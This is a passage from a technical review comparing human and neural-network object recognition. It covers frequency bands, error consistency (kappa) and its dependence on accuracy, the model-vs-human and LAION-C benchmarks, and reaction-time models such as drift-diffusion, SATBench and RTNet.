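The thresholds of De Cesarei and colleagues seem to conflict with a human channel at 28 to 56 cycles per image. People still categorised 80% of pictures correctly when the pictures contained nothing above 10.8 cycles per image (the low-pass threshold) or nothing below 65 (the high-pass threshold). Neither kind of picture had any content in the proposed channel, so choosing between animals and vehicles does not require those frequencies, although it is an easier task than choosing among 16 categories.

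Both findings can be correct because photographs carry redundant information in different frequency bands. When a filter removes the band a person normally uses, they can often use another. Masking leaves every band in place, and people who keep relying on their usual band when it is masked will do badly, even though the information is available in other bands. Masking is therefore a better measure of which bands an observer normally uses, because filtering measures which bands they are able to use.

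The distinction matters even more for networks, which can be easily misled by changes in a frequency band without being able to recognise much from that band alone. De Cesarei and colleagues describe a "deficit" for high frequencies because their networks failed on high-pass pictures that people could still categorise. But Shao and colleagues found that the alterations that most easily fool standard networks have most of their energy at high frequencies, so those networks are very sensitive to fine detail. Perhaps networks use fine texture to adjust a decision based on coarser structure, or perhaps high-pass pictures are too unlike anything in their training.

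Brain recordings from people also show that noise can produce a response without doing much harm to recognition. In the 2026 study by Subramanian and colleagues, ten people looked at noise and at noisy pictures in a scanner. Noise spanning about 2 octaves produced a response above the criterion level in the first visual area of the cortex. In the ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing, the range was about 5 octaves. But the range of noise that stopped a computer from identifying the picture from brain activity was about 2 octaves throughout. The later area thus responds to noise at many frequencies where noise does little harm to recognition. Likewise, a network's response to noise in a band is poor evidence that it needs that band.

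### Newer models

Most of the networks in these comparisons date from 2012 to 2021, and people no longer have a general advantage. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) report in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* that many recent models outperform people in band-limited noise. They credit larger models and training sets, and training that combines pictures with language. The conference abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't name the models, so the size of the lead is unclear. Wolff and colleagues (2026) also note that models now outperform people on some distortions in the standard set developed from the Geirhos experiments.

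Models trained on both pictures and language also did better than people on heavily occluded photographs in a rapid categorisation task, while most models trained on pictures alone did much worse as more of the object was covered (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025). Occlusion removes whole regions and leaves the rest sharp, so this result may not apply to blur or noise. Researchers have also begun to fit psychometric functions to the responses of multimodal language models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* fits them to the models' verbal answers to questions about band-filtered noise.

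Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind do not fully measure human vision. This is hard to dispute for accuracy. While networks were less accurate than people, a higher score also meant a closer match to human performance, but a model that tolerates more noise than people in every frequency band differs from them just as a weaker model does. The shape of the tuning curve can still be used to compare networks with people, provided its bandwidth does not depend on the overall level of tolerance.

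Subramanian and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that newer models may tolerate noise through a mechanism unlike the brain's. Some training methods push a network to represent a noisy picture exactly as it represents the clean one. The ventral temporal cortex, however, still responds weakly to noise, and a person looking at a car in fog can see both. They did not test any such model, but others could check their idea. If it is right, noise level should be harder to read from the late layers of these models than from the corresponding areas of the brain.

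## Whether people and models fail on the same images

A person and a model can have the same accuracy at every level of blur and still fail on different pictures. Suppose that at one level each gets 80 out of 100 pictures right, but the person misses 20 objects that are partly hidden and the model misses 20 others that have unusual surfaces. If they also make equally many errors at every other level, and never on the same picture, their psychometric functions and thresholds will be identical. Finding the difference requires comparing their answers picture by picture.

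### Error consistency

Two observers agree on a picture, in the sense used here, if both get it right or both get it wrong. The agreement expected by chance, which De Cesarei and colleagues also used, is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for accuracies p₁ and p₂, or 68% if both observers are 80% correct. Error consistency, κ, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the room left above chance:

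$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

If two observers who are both 80% correct agree on 76% of the pictures, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. For these two observers, everything depends on how many errors they share:

| Pictures both get wrong, out of 100 | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
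| 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

A κ of 0.25 here means four more shared errors per 100 pictures than chance would produce. The ratio De Cesarei and colleagues calculated would be 1.12. Unlike that ratio, κ always has a maximum of 1 when the observers are equally accurate and make some errors.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure for comparing people with networks, adapting it from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters. David Green, who studied hearing, had already argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict responses to single stimuli and not only averages.

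The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes and the cue-conflict pictures used to measure shape bias. On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The average κ with a person was 0.080 for AlexNet, from 2012, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had presented as the best model of the primate visual system. The κ between CORnet-S and the ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the feedback had hardly changed which pictures CORnet-S got wrong. Silhouettes were the exception, because networks with better ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on them.

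Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for using the same strategy. But if errors came only from random noise inside each observer, two people with exactly the same strategy would fail on different pictures, and κ would be near zero. The agreement between people is therefore a better benchmark for a model than a κ of 1.

### Seventeen experiments and 52 models

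The large 2018 comparison of twelve degradations showed different pictures to different people, so it could not provide this yardstick. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the twelve experiments, showing the same pictures to all four people in each. They added five experiments with sketches, stylised pictures, line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict pictures; three of these experiments reused existing data. The full set has 85,120 trials from 90 people and is known as the model-vs-human benchmark.

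The 52 models ranged from standard convolutional networks to vision transformers and a CLIP-type model, and were trained on anywhere from about one million to 940 million pictures. Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for each person in each condition, such as one noise level, and then averaged the results. They left out the easiest condition of each of the twelve degradation experiments, and any condition in which people got less than 20% of the pictures right.

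Researchers need to calculate κ separately within each condition. Suppose two observers are both 95% correct in mild noise and 25% correct in strong noise, and their errors are unrelated at each level. κ is then 0 at each level, but pooling equal numbers of images from the two levels raises it to 0.51, only because both observers fail more often in strong noise.

By 2021 the best models were more accurate than people in most of the experiments, but people still agreed with one another about the hard pictures far more than any model agreed with people. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin in accuracy but had a low κ with them. The CLIP-type model made the most human-like errors, and Wolff and colleagues later made a model of this type agree more with people by blurring its input.

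In the experiments with sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and low-pass pictures, κ rose almost in step with a model's accuracy. On sketches, a few models trained on very large collections agreed more with people than with standard networks. In the other twelve experiments, which included uniform noise, high-pass filtering and phase noise, more accurate models were no more human-like in their errors.

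Models of all designs agreed with each other much more than with people, and their agreement seemed to depend most on the training pictures. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which were trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one of which was trained on stylised pictures. On silhouettes, the two values were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks with the same training set learn the same shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the label without defining the object.

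### What unequal accuracy does to κ

Although κ corrects for chance, it still depends on accuracy. Two observers who differ in accuracy by 40 percentage points must disagree on at least 40% of the pictures, which limits how high κ can be. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a helpful way to think about values in between. Imagine that a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a randomly chosen fraction c of the pictures, and on the rest is right or wrong independently of the person. If p₁ is the person's accuracy, then

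$$\kappa=c\,\frac{2p_1(1-p_1)}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

When the two are equally accurate, the fraction on the right equals 1 and κ is simply c. The worked example with a κ of 0.25 is thus equivalent to copying on a quarter of the pictures. Nobody supposes that models really copy people, but "a quarter of the results copied" is easier to grasp than a correlation-like number. With unequal accuracies the interpretation breaks down, as it does here for a person who is 80% correct:

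| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ | κ if the model copies 20% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | impossible |

The same amount of copying gives a κ of 0.11 for a weak model and 0.28 for a strong one. One way to avoid this is to choose pictures on which people's accuracy is 50%. For any model, the fraction in the formula is then 1, so κ equals c.

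Klein and colleagues write that equally accurate observers can have any κ from −1 to 1, but this is true only at 50% accuracy. The earlier table shows that κ cannot go below −0.25 at 80% accuracy, which agrees with the bounds in the 2020 paper.

These limits probably explain part of the split between the two groups of experiments. People were more accurate than most models on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, so more accurate models were closer to human accuracy and had a higher maximum possible κ. In the other twelve experiments, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further gains widened the gap. The cue-conflict results need similar caution because the scoring counts the shape as the right answer, while standard networks mostly answer with the texture. If people were 80% correct and a network 20%, κ could not exceed 0.12, so a value of 0.068 may largely reflect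 the networks' texture bias.

Differences in accuracy also affect the comparison between people and models, because a person and a model often differ more in accuracy than two people do. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the conditions with a large mismatch, but this would have scored each model on a different set of conditions. They also argue that a difference in accuracy is a real difference in behaviour. That is reasonable, but accuracy can be measured separately, and most readers will take a low κ to mean that the errors fall on different pictures.

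### How many pictures κ needs

The 2020 study gave confidence intervals, but the 2021 benchmark and several later papers reported κ without them. Klein and colleagues estimated an interval with a bootstrap. They repeatedly sampled the pictures at random with replacement, kept both observers' results for each picture, and recalculated κ for each sample.

Confidence intervals for κ are wide. In the worked example, where κ is 0.25, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.07 to 0.43 with 160 pictures, the number in the benchmark's smallest conditions, and from 0.18 to 0.32 with 1,000 pictures. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models.

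The benchmark's final scores are steadier because they average over many conditions and people. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation, people remained more consistent with each other than any model was with them. The ranking of the models was less secure, as each model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original order and the resampled ones averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The bootstrap resampled only pictures, so it does not show how much the scores would change with four different participants.

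The researchers found more uncertainty in Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their match to primate brain activity and behaviour, which includes κ from the same experiments. The CLIP-type model again ranked first, but any of the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so the researchers had to simulate them with the copying formula and an assumed accuracy for each model. The resulting intervals are rough, but the most optimistic assumption gives a lower limit on their width.

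They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. This doesn't quite fit their other advice, that people should be 50% correct so that κ equals the proportion copied. The 75% target is a compromise, since people lose motivation when they fail half the time. When people are about 75% correct, κ exactly equals the proportion copied only for models that are also about 75% correct.

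Near-perfect accuracy makes κ unstable as well as imprecise. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) gives an example with 99 pictures. Both observers get the same 96 right and the same one wrong, and each makes one further error that the other avoids, so κ is 0.49. Adding a single picture that both get wrong raises κ to 0.66, while removing the one shared error from the original 99 lowers it to −0.01. When observers are about half right, one more shared error has little effect, moving κ from 0.96 to 0.9604 in the paper's other example.

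Because of this instability, experimenters who want to study errors on ordinary photographs degrade them. The 2026 study used only eight easy categories and removed ambiguous pictures by hand. People and networks then made too few errors on clean pictures for a reliable κ. κ was reliable when the pictures had noise or blur, and it stayed below about 0.4 between people and networks at exposures from 8.3 to 267 ms.

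Bad labels could also produce agreement. If a photograph of a boat is labelled "car", a person and a model who both answer "boat" are both scored as making the same error. Klein and colleagues checked the undegraded pictures from the earlier experiments. Of the 788 that anyone had misclassified, at least 74 had ambiguous labels or similar faults. Removing faulty pictures changed the average κ between people from 0.43 to 0.40, well within the noise, so bad labels had not produced the earlier result.

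The choice of pictures can matter far more. With clean photographs, the κ between ResNet-50 and a CLIP-type transformer was 0.67 on pictures ResNet-50 had not seen in training and 0.0 on pictures from its training set, even though each set had more than 1,000 pictures. ResNet-50 probably made too few errors on the pictures it had trained on for a useful comparison. With noisy or blurred pictures, the two sets gave nearly the same results (the correlation across pairs of models was above 0.93). κ therefore depends on the pictures as well as the two observers, and a value from clean photographs may be a poor guide to the value for degraded ones.

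### Which wrong answer they give

κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a blurred car a boat and a model calls it a bottle, κ counts this as agreement. A confusion matrix, which lists how often an observer gives each answer for each true category, would distinguish these errors. But it pools all pictures of a category, so two observers can each mistake 10% of cars for boats, and have matching entries in their matrices, without ever making the mistake on the same car.

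*Misclassification agreement* applies Cohen's kappa to the answers two observers gave for the pictures they both got wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) studied this measure alongside κ and a comparison of errors by category, and found that the three partly overlapped and partly complemented each other. The category comparison doesn't require both observers to see the same pictures, so it can compare errors on blurred pictures with errors on noisy ones.

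Misclassification agreement uses very little of the data. Two observers who are 80% correct with a κ of 0.25 share only eight errors per 100 pictures, and the measure is calculated from those eight alone. The 2025 paper by Klein and colleagues describes a method that Goel and colleagues developed for language models. The method avoids this problem by comparing the observers' actual answers on all pictures and adjusting the expected agreement for accuracy.

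Human data show that the measures can diverge. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports that people agreed strongly about which low-contrast pictures were hard but hardly at all on the wrong answers, presumably because a picture that has faded to grey doesn't resemble any particular object. With one of the eidolon distortions, κ was comparatively low and misclassification agreement exceptionally high, both among people and between people and models. When that distortion makes one object look like another, it apparently misleads people and networks in the same way.

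### Whether the measures agree with one another

These measures often rank models differently, which suggests that they don't all capture one underlying quality of being human-like. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared measures using data from Brain-Score and three other sources. Across 80 models and 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Measures of behaviour from the same experiments agreed well with each other, but they agreed only weakly with measures of brain activity, and some of the correlations were negative.

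Even measures of the same general type did not always correlate closely with each other. One behavioural measure, which tests whether a model picks the same odd one out of three pictures as people do, correlated better with the match to the primary visual cortex than with other behavioural measures. Another, which compares the parts of a picture that a model relies on with the parts that people pick out as important, had no significant correlation with any other measure.

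Ahlert and colleagues conclude that similarity to human vision has several dimensions, assuming the measures are sound. Noise could account for some of the disagreement between measures, though. If only half the variation in each of two measures is reliable, we shouldn't expect their correlation to exceed 0.5, even if they measure the same thing. The intervals for κ are wide, so the figure of 0.198 probably understates how much the underlying qualities have in common, but noise alone doesn't explain reliably negative correlations.

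The low agreement makes any overall score hard to interpret. In Brain-Score's average of brain and behaviour scores, behaviour explained 95% of the variance in the average and brain activity 33%. The two models with the highest averages ranked 71st and 75th on brain activity. Averaging the models' ranks instead of their scores gave an order that correlated just 0.47 with the original. Calling a model "the most human-like" therefore means little without naming the measure.

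*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* reports that when two models make similar errors, their internal representations tend to be similar too. This finding doesn't obviously extend to people and models, because models compared with each other often share designs and training pictures.

### Corruptions that models have not seen

Models that learn from huge collections of web pictures already see plenty of blur and noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger corruptions, each at five strengths. One turns the picture into a mosaic, replacing its tiles with small photographs of matching colour. Another, "glitched", shifts strips of the picture horizontally and displaces its colours, and a third redraws the scene in short vertical lines. The other three cover the picture with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches from other photographs ("stickers"),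 or alternately lighten and darken the squares of a grid.

Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, so the results don't depend on a very short exposure. The researchers tested 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models from 2024. There were 16 possible answers, and the percentages below are averages over the five strengths.

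| Corruption | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
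| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

People did about as well as the best models when the corruption rearranged or redrew the whole picture. The best models did far better than people when it covered parts of the picture or changed the brightness locally. At the highest strength, the stickers hide over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models classify what is left of the background, which would be a sensible strategy but not what most people would call recognising the object.

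The κ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the appendix. Li and colleagues infer that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The accuracy results are solid, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Each picture had only one human viewer, so there is no κ between people to compare with, and 0.4 might be close to what two people would have achieved. The paper also describes comparing each model with a single list of all human responses. If that list pooled the five corruption strengths, some of the κ came from strong corruption being hard for both people and models, so the reported values overstate their agreement on individual pictures. Showing a few hundred of the same pictures to several people, and calculating κ separately for each strength, would settle both points.

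### Arranging degradations by human difficulty

A blur of 10 pixels and a noise level of 0.35 have no common scale, so a study that compares κ in blur with κ in noise may really be comparing an easy condition with a hard one. Xu and colleagues put 14 of the 17 kinds of picture in the model-vs-human benchmark on one scale, based on how much each condition lowers human accuracy. They convert each person's accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), and calculate

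$$\Delta=\frac{\text{mean log-odds, degraded}-\text{mean log-odds, undegraded}}{\text{standard deviation, undegraded}}$$

For undegraded pictures, the log-odds of a correct answer had a mean of 2.14, or about 89% correct, and a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which everyone is 50% correct has log-odds of 0, which is 7.6 standard deviations below that mean, so it scores −7.6 whether the cause is blur, noise or low contrast. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. The researchers left the extreme group out of the model comparison because people were at chance there, so there was no pattern of human errors to match.

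Human errors depended more on difficulty than on the kind of degradation. In the near group, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, perhaps because mild degradation mainly causes errors on pictures that were already ambiguous. In the far group, errors varied more from person to person.

Of the 31 models, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were in the near group, but the order reversed in the far group. Averaging over all strengths, as the 2021 benchmark did, hides this reversal. Models trained on pictures with captions did well in both groups. Overall, no model came close to the level of agreement between people, although several approached it on misclassification agreement in the near group.

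Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features that each kind of network relies on, such as texture for convolutional networks. Unequal accuracy could also produce much of it, because the new scale equates conditions for people but not for models. If people are 40% correct in a far condition and a convolutional network has dropped to chance, at 6%, κ cannot exceed about 0.18. Likewise, in a near condition, the maximum κ is lower for a transformer that beats people than for a network that matches them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adjusting the degradation for each model until its accuracy matches people's on the same photographs, but then people and models would no longer see identical pictures. Comparing only the models that match people in a given condition avoids that problem, but leaves a smaller and different set of models each time.

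The scores also depend on four people per condition in most of the experiments, which gives six pairs. Each score divides a model's agreement with people by the average agreement within those pairs, so if the four people agree unusually closely, every model scores lower in that condition. This hardly affects the order of models within a condition, but it changes how much each condition counts in the average.

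The models trained on captioned pictures were versions of CLIP and BLIP, designs from 2021 and 2022. They are much simpler than the multimodal language models of 2026, which neither this study nor *LAION-C* tested. The newer models could take the same 16-choice test without retraining. The human answers for the benchmark are already public, so a first estimate of these models' κ would need no new participants.

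## Reaction time, viewing time and speed–accuracy trade-offs

Accuracy and κ don't measure reaction time. Someone who names a blurred car in half a second scores the same as someone who needs three seconds, although the second person probably found it harder. Matching people's timing as well as their errors would be a stricter test for a model. However, most networks have no reaction time to compare, and experiments on people involve several kinds of time that are easy to confuse.

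### Three kinds of time

The experimenter sets the exposure duration, which is how long the picture stays visible, and the response deadline, which is the latest moment at which an answer counts. Reaction time is how long the observer takes to respond, usually measured from when the picture appears.

A short exposure doesn't force a quick decision. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, for example, people had 1,500 ms after the mask to answer, and their brains could use some of that time to keep processing the picture. *Time^2* (2026) presents an experimental framework for separating stimulus time from processing time in the brain.

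The usual task names are confusing. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* points out that researchers often call a task "fixed-duration" even when the exposure varies from trial to trial, because the experimenter decides when the observer answers. In a "reaction-time" task, the observer decides when to answer.

When people answer in their own time, they take longer over harder pictures. Suppose they get 95% of easy pictures right in 500 ms and 70% of hard ones right in 800 ms. A graph of accuracy against reaction time would then slope downward, as if taking longer made people less accurate. If they must instead answer at a beep, they have the same time for easy and hard pictures, and accuracy normally rises with the time allowed, which is the speed–accuracy trade-off.

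### Weak evidence, caution and slow hands

The drift-diffusion model is the standard account of accuracy and reaction time in quick two-choice tasks. It assumes that the observer takes a stream of noisy samples from the picture and adds them up. In a choice between animal and car, samples that favour "animal" raise the total and samples that favour "car" lower it. The observer answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary.

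The main quantities, which *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* links to separate psychological processes, are:

- the drift rate v, the average speed at which evidence builds up, which depends on the quality of the stimulus;
- the boundary separation a, which is larger when the observer is more cautious;
- the non-decision time t₀, which covers the early processing of the picture and the movement of the hand.

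If the total starts midway between the boundaries, time is in seconds and the noise in the samples has a standard deviation of 1 per square root of a second, then

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-av}},\qquad \text{mean reaction time}=t_0+\frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{2}\right)$$

The table shows what happens when one quantity changes at a time.

| | v | a | t₀ | Accuracy | Mean reaction time |
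|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.5 | 300 ms | 95.3% | 639 ms |
| Weaker evidence | 1 | 1.5 | 300 ms | 81.8% | 776 ms |
| Greater caution | 2 | 2 | 300 ms | 98.2% | 782 ms |
| Slower hand | 2 | 1.5 | 440 ms | 95.3% | 779 ms |

Weaker evidence, greater caution and slower hand movement each add about 140 ms to reaction time. Weaker evidence lowers accuracy by 13.5 points, greater caution raises it by about 3, and slower hand movement doesn't change it. A longer reaction time to noisy pictures therefore doesn't by itself show that the evidence was weaker, because people may also be more careful when pictures look bad. Mixing clean and noisy pictures at random helps, because people can't adjust their caution in advance if they don't know which kind is coming.

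Weaker evidence alone makes answers slower and less accurate. But the observers tested by Ashtiani and colleagues were both fastest and least accurate with low-band pictures at the finer category levels. In the model, they must therefore also have been less cautious with these pictures or had a shorter non-decision time.

Treating non-decision time as a separate stage is a simplification. Dmochowski and Norcia (2015), in *Cortical Components of Reaction-Time during Perceptual Decisions in Humans*, recorded brain activity while people judged moving dots, and found that activity probably coming from the motor system built up at the same time as the evidence. Subtracting a fixed movement time from a reaction time may therefore misestimate the time spent on seeing.

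A bigger limitation for comparisons with networks is that the drift-diffusion model never processes a picture. Researchers estimate v from people's answers, so the model can't predict how much a particular blur will slow them down. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* makes a similar criticism of evidence-accumulation models in general, which usually don't specify how a picture becomes evidence.

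### Giving a network a reaction time

Networks have the opposite limitation. An ordinary feedforward network does start from the picture, but it performs the same calculations whatever the picture shows. A boat in clear weather and a boat in heavy noise take the same time on the same computer, and stopping halfway gives no answer at all. Researchers have proposed several quantities that can vary between pictures and stand in for reaction time:

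- **Early exits.** Extra classifiers sit partway through the network, and the time is the depth of the first one that is confident enough.
- **Recurrent steps.** Some layers feed their activity back into the network, and the time is the number of cycles before the answer is confident enough.
- **Evidence accumulated to a bound.** The network processes the picture repeatedly, with some randomness, and adds up the outputs. The time is the number of passes before one category's total reaches a threshold.
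- **Uncertainty over time.** A recurrent network runs for a fixed number of steps, and the measure is its total uncertainty over the whole run.

For example, a recurrent network's confidence in "boat" might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9 over five steps. With a threshold of 0.6 the network answers at step 3, and with a threshold of 0.8 at step 4. A higher threshold corresponds to greater caution. Confidence would rise more slowly for a noisier picture, which corresponds to weaker evidence. Summing uncertainty (one minus confidence) over the five steps gives 1.75 and requires no threshold.

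None of these measures is in milliseconds. To plot people and networks on one graph, researchers have to choose how many milliseconds a network step represents and how much time to allow for the eye to take in the image and the hand to respond. The graph can show whether time affects people and networks similarly, but not whether they are equally fast.

### Early exits in noise

In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) compared people with MSDNet, a convolutional network they fitted with seven exits. The pictures were greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide and belong to ten classes. Five people pressed one of ten letter keys when a beep sounded, 200 to 1,000 ms after the picture appeared. The researchers measured the network's time as the number of calculations needed to reach each exit, from 3.6 to 12.2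 million.

People became more accurate with more time, and the network with more computation, but the network needed far more noise to bring its accuracy into the same range as people's. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 affected a person as much as 0.75 affected the network. Efficiency is the ratio of the squares of these values, so human efficiency was (0.06/0.75)², or about 0.6% of the network's.

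This result is unusual because standard networks of the time usually tolerated less noise than people. The network's training had included pictures with noise of standard deviation up to 0.15, which probably helped. People had at most a second to answer and had to remember which key stood for which class. Even in very mild noise, most got only 40 to 50% right at the longest deadline. The 0.6% figure describes people under those conditions and shouldn't be generalised to human vision as a whole.

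Kumbhar and colleagues conclude that early exits are a promising model of human reaction time because the curves for the network and for people had similar shapes, but the evidence is thin. Only one person did the task at several noise levels, and only that person knew the purpose of the experiment. The researchers also aligned the time scales by eye, so that 400 ms corresponded to no calculations and 1,000 ms to 11 million. If researchers can freely choose the scale, starting point and noise level, many curves that rise from chance accuracy and then level off would overlap.

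### The speed–accuracy benchmark

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger study. They released it as a preprint, *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022), and published the final version as *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025). They tested 148 people online with ImageNet photographs from the 16 categories used by Geirhos and colleagues. Of the participants, 58 saw colour and greyscale pictures, 45 saw greyscale pictures with three strengths of noise, and 45 saw colour pictures with three strengths of blur.

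In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, a beep sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the picture appeared, and people had to click on a category at the beep, with 200 ms of leeway. Each deadline had its own block of 200 scored trials. The picture stayed on the screen until the person answered. The researchers prefer leaving the picture up to showing it briefly and then masking it, because a network can also use its input for as long as it runs.

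People's accuracy rose smoothly with time, from about chance to as much as 75%, and it rose nearly as steeply at every level of noise and blur. Accuracy at the shortest deadline is weak evidence about vision, though, because some people may have recognised the picture but not moved the mouse in time. On average they responded more than 100 ms after the 500 ms beep, and the researchers replaced missing answers with random categories.

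The five networks learned the 16 categories from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and each produced answers at five steps, one for each deadline.

| Network | What counts as a step | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | An early exit | Poor fit; accuracy rises too steeply |
| SCAN | An early exit, with a combined answer at the end | Good fit in noise, poor in blur; accuracy rises too little |
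| ConvRNN | A recurrent cycle | Poor fit |
| CNet-parallel | An update of all layers at once | Good fit; rises about as gradually as people |
| CNet-serial | One more finished block of layers | Good fit |

CNet-parallel is a cascade in which later layers start processing partial results from earlier ones. The researchers measured fit by the average difference between the accuracies of networks and people. They also compared the curves for each category, and only the two CNets' curves had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. MSDNet, which had looked promising in 2020, did badly when the network and people saw the same amounts of noise.

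Subramanian and colleagues conclude that cascaded networks are the most promising, but CNet-serial also fitted well, even though it doesn't update its layers in parallel. Unlike the other networks in the study, both CNets were trained with a method that allows more error in early answers than in late ones. The training method may therefore matter more than the cascade, as the researchers partly recognise when they discuss why the CNets did well.

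The claim that CNets capture the human trade-off "across all noise and blur conditions" also seems overstated. On degraded pictures, the CNets' best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of what people achieved without a deadline, while people's best accuracy under a deadline never fell below 40% of that level. A network may gain accuracy with time as gradually as people do and still be much worse at categorising blurred pictures.

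The choice of time scale is also open to some doubt. The preprint measured time by the number of calculations, and the article used the step number. The article treats the two as interchangeable because they correlated at 0.70 or more in every network. But any five numbers that never decrease correlate at 0.71 or more with the sequence 1 to 5, even if the first four are identical and only the last is higher. The correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 for ConvRNN and the CNets suggest that the amount of work per step was nearly constant. The correlations for SCAN (0.70) and MSDNet (0.72) are about as low as they could be, so the choice of scale could change the shape of their curves considerably.

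### When the picture determines the time

In the benchmark, the experimenter set how long both people and networks had. A model of reaction time also has to predict which pictures will take longer when there is no deadline.

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, built a model for this purpose by combining a network with an accumulation process. In an ordinary network, each connection has a fixed strength, or weight. RTNet has a range of plausible values for each weight and works as follows:

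1. It draws a random value for every weight, which produces one complete network with the design of AlexNet.
2. This network processes the picture and gives each category a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1.
3. RTNet adds the scores to a running total for each category.
4. It repeats these steps with new random weights until one total reaches a threshold. That category is the answer, and the number of passes is the reaction time.

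With a threshold of 3, a category that scores 0.9 on every pass is chosen after four passes, and one that scores 0.4 is chosen after eight. Each category has its own total in this race model, so it can handle more than two choices, unlike the basic drift-diffusion model.

Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with 60 people on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in weaker or stronger noise. Each picture appeared for 300 ms. People had no deadline, but they had to favour speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Everyone saw the same 480 pictures twice. The researchers also tested MSDNet, CNet and BLNet (a recurrent network of the same type as the benchmark's ConvRNN). They trained 60 copies of each model.

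All 60 people responded more slowly when the noise was stronger, as did 58 copies of RTNet and 59 of BLNet, but only 36 of MSDNet and 23 of CNet. People also took longer over wrong answers than right ones. MSDNet was quicker when wrong because most of its errors came from its early exits. On the second viewing, people changed their answer for 36% of the pictures and RTNet for 20%, while the other three models always repeated their first answer.

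The next table shows how well the models predicted people's results on individual pictures. The researchers correlated each person's results with a model's, averaged these correlations, and expressed the average as a percentage of the correlation between one person and the rest of the group.

| Model | Accuracy | Reaction time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
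| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |

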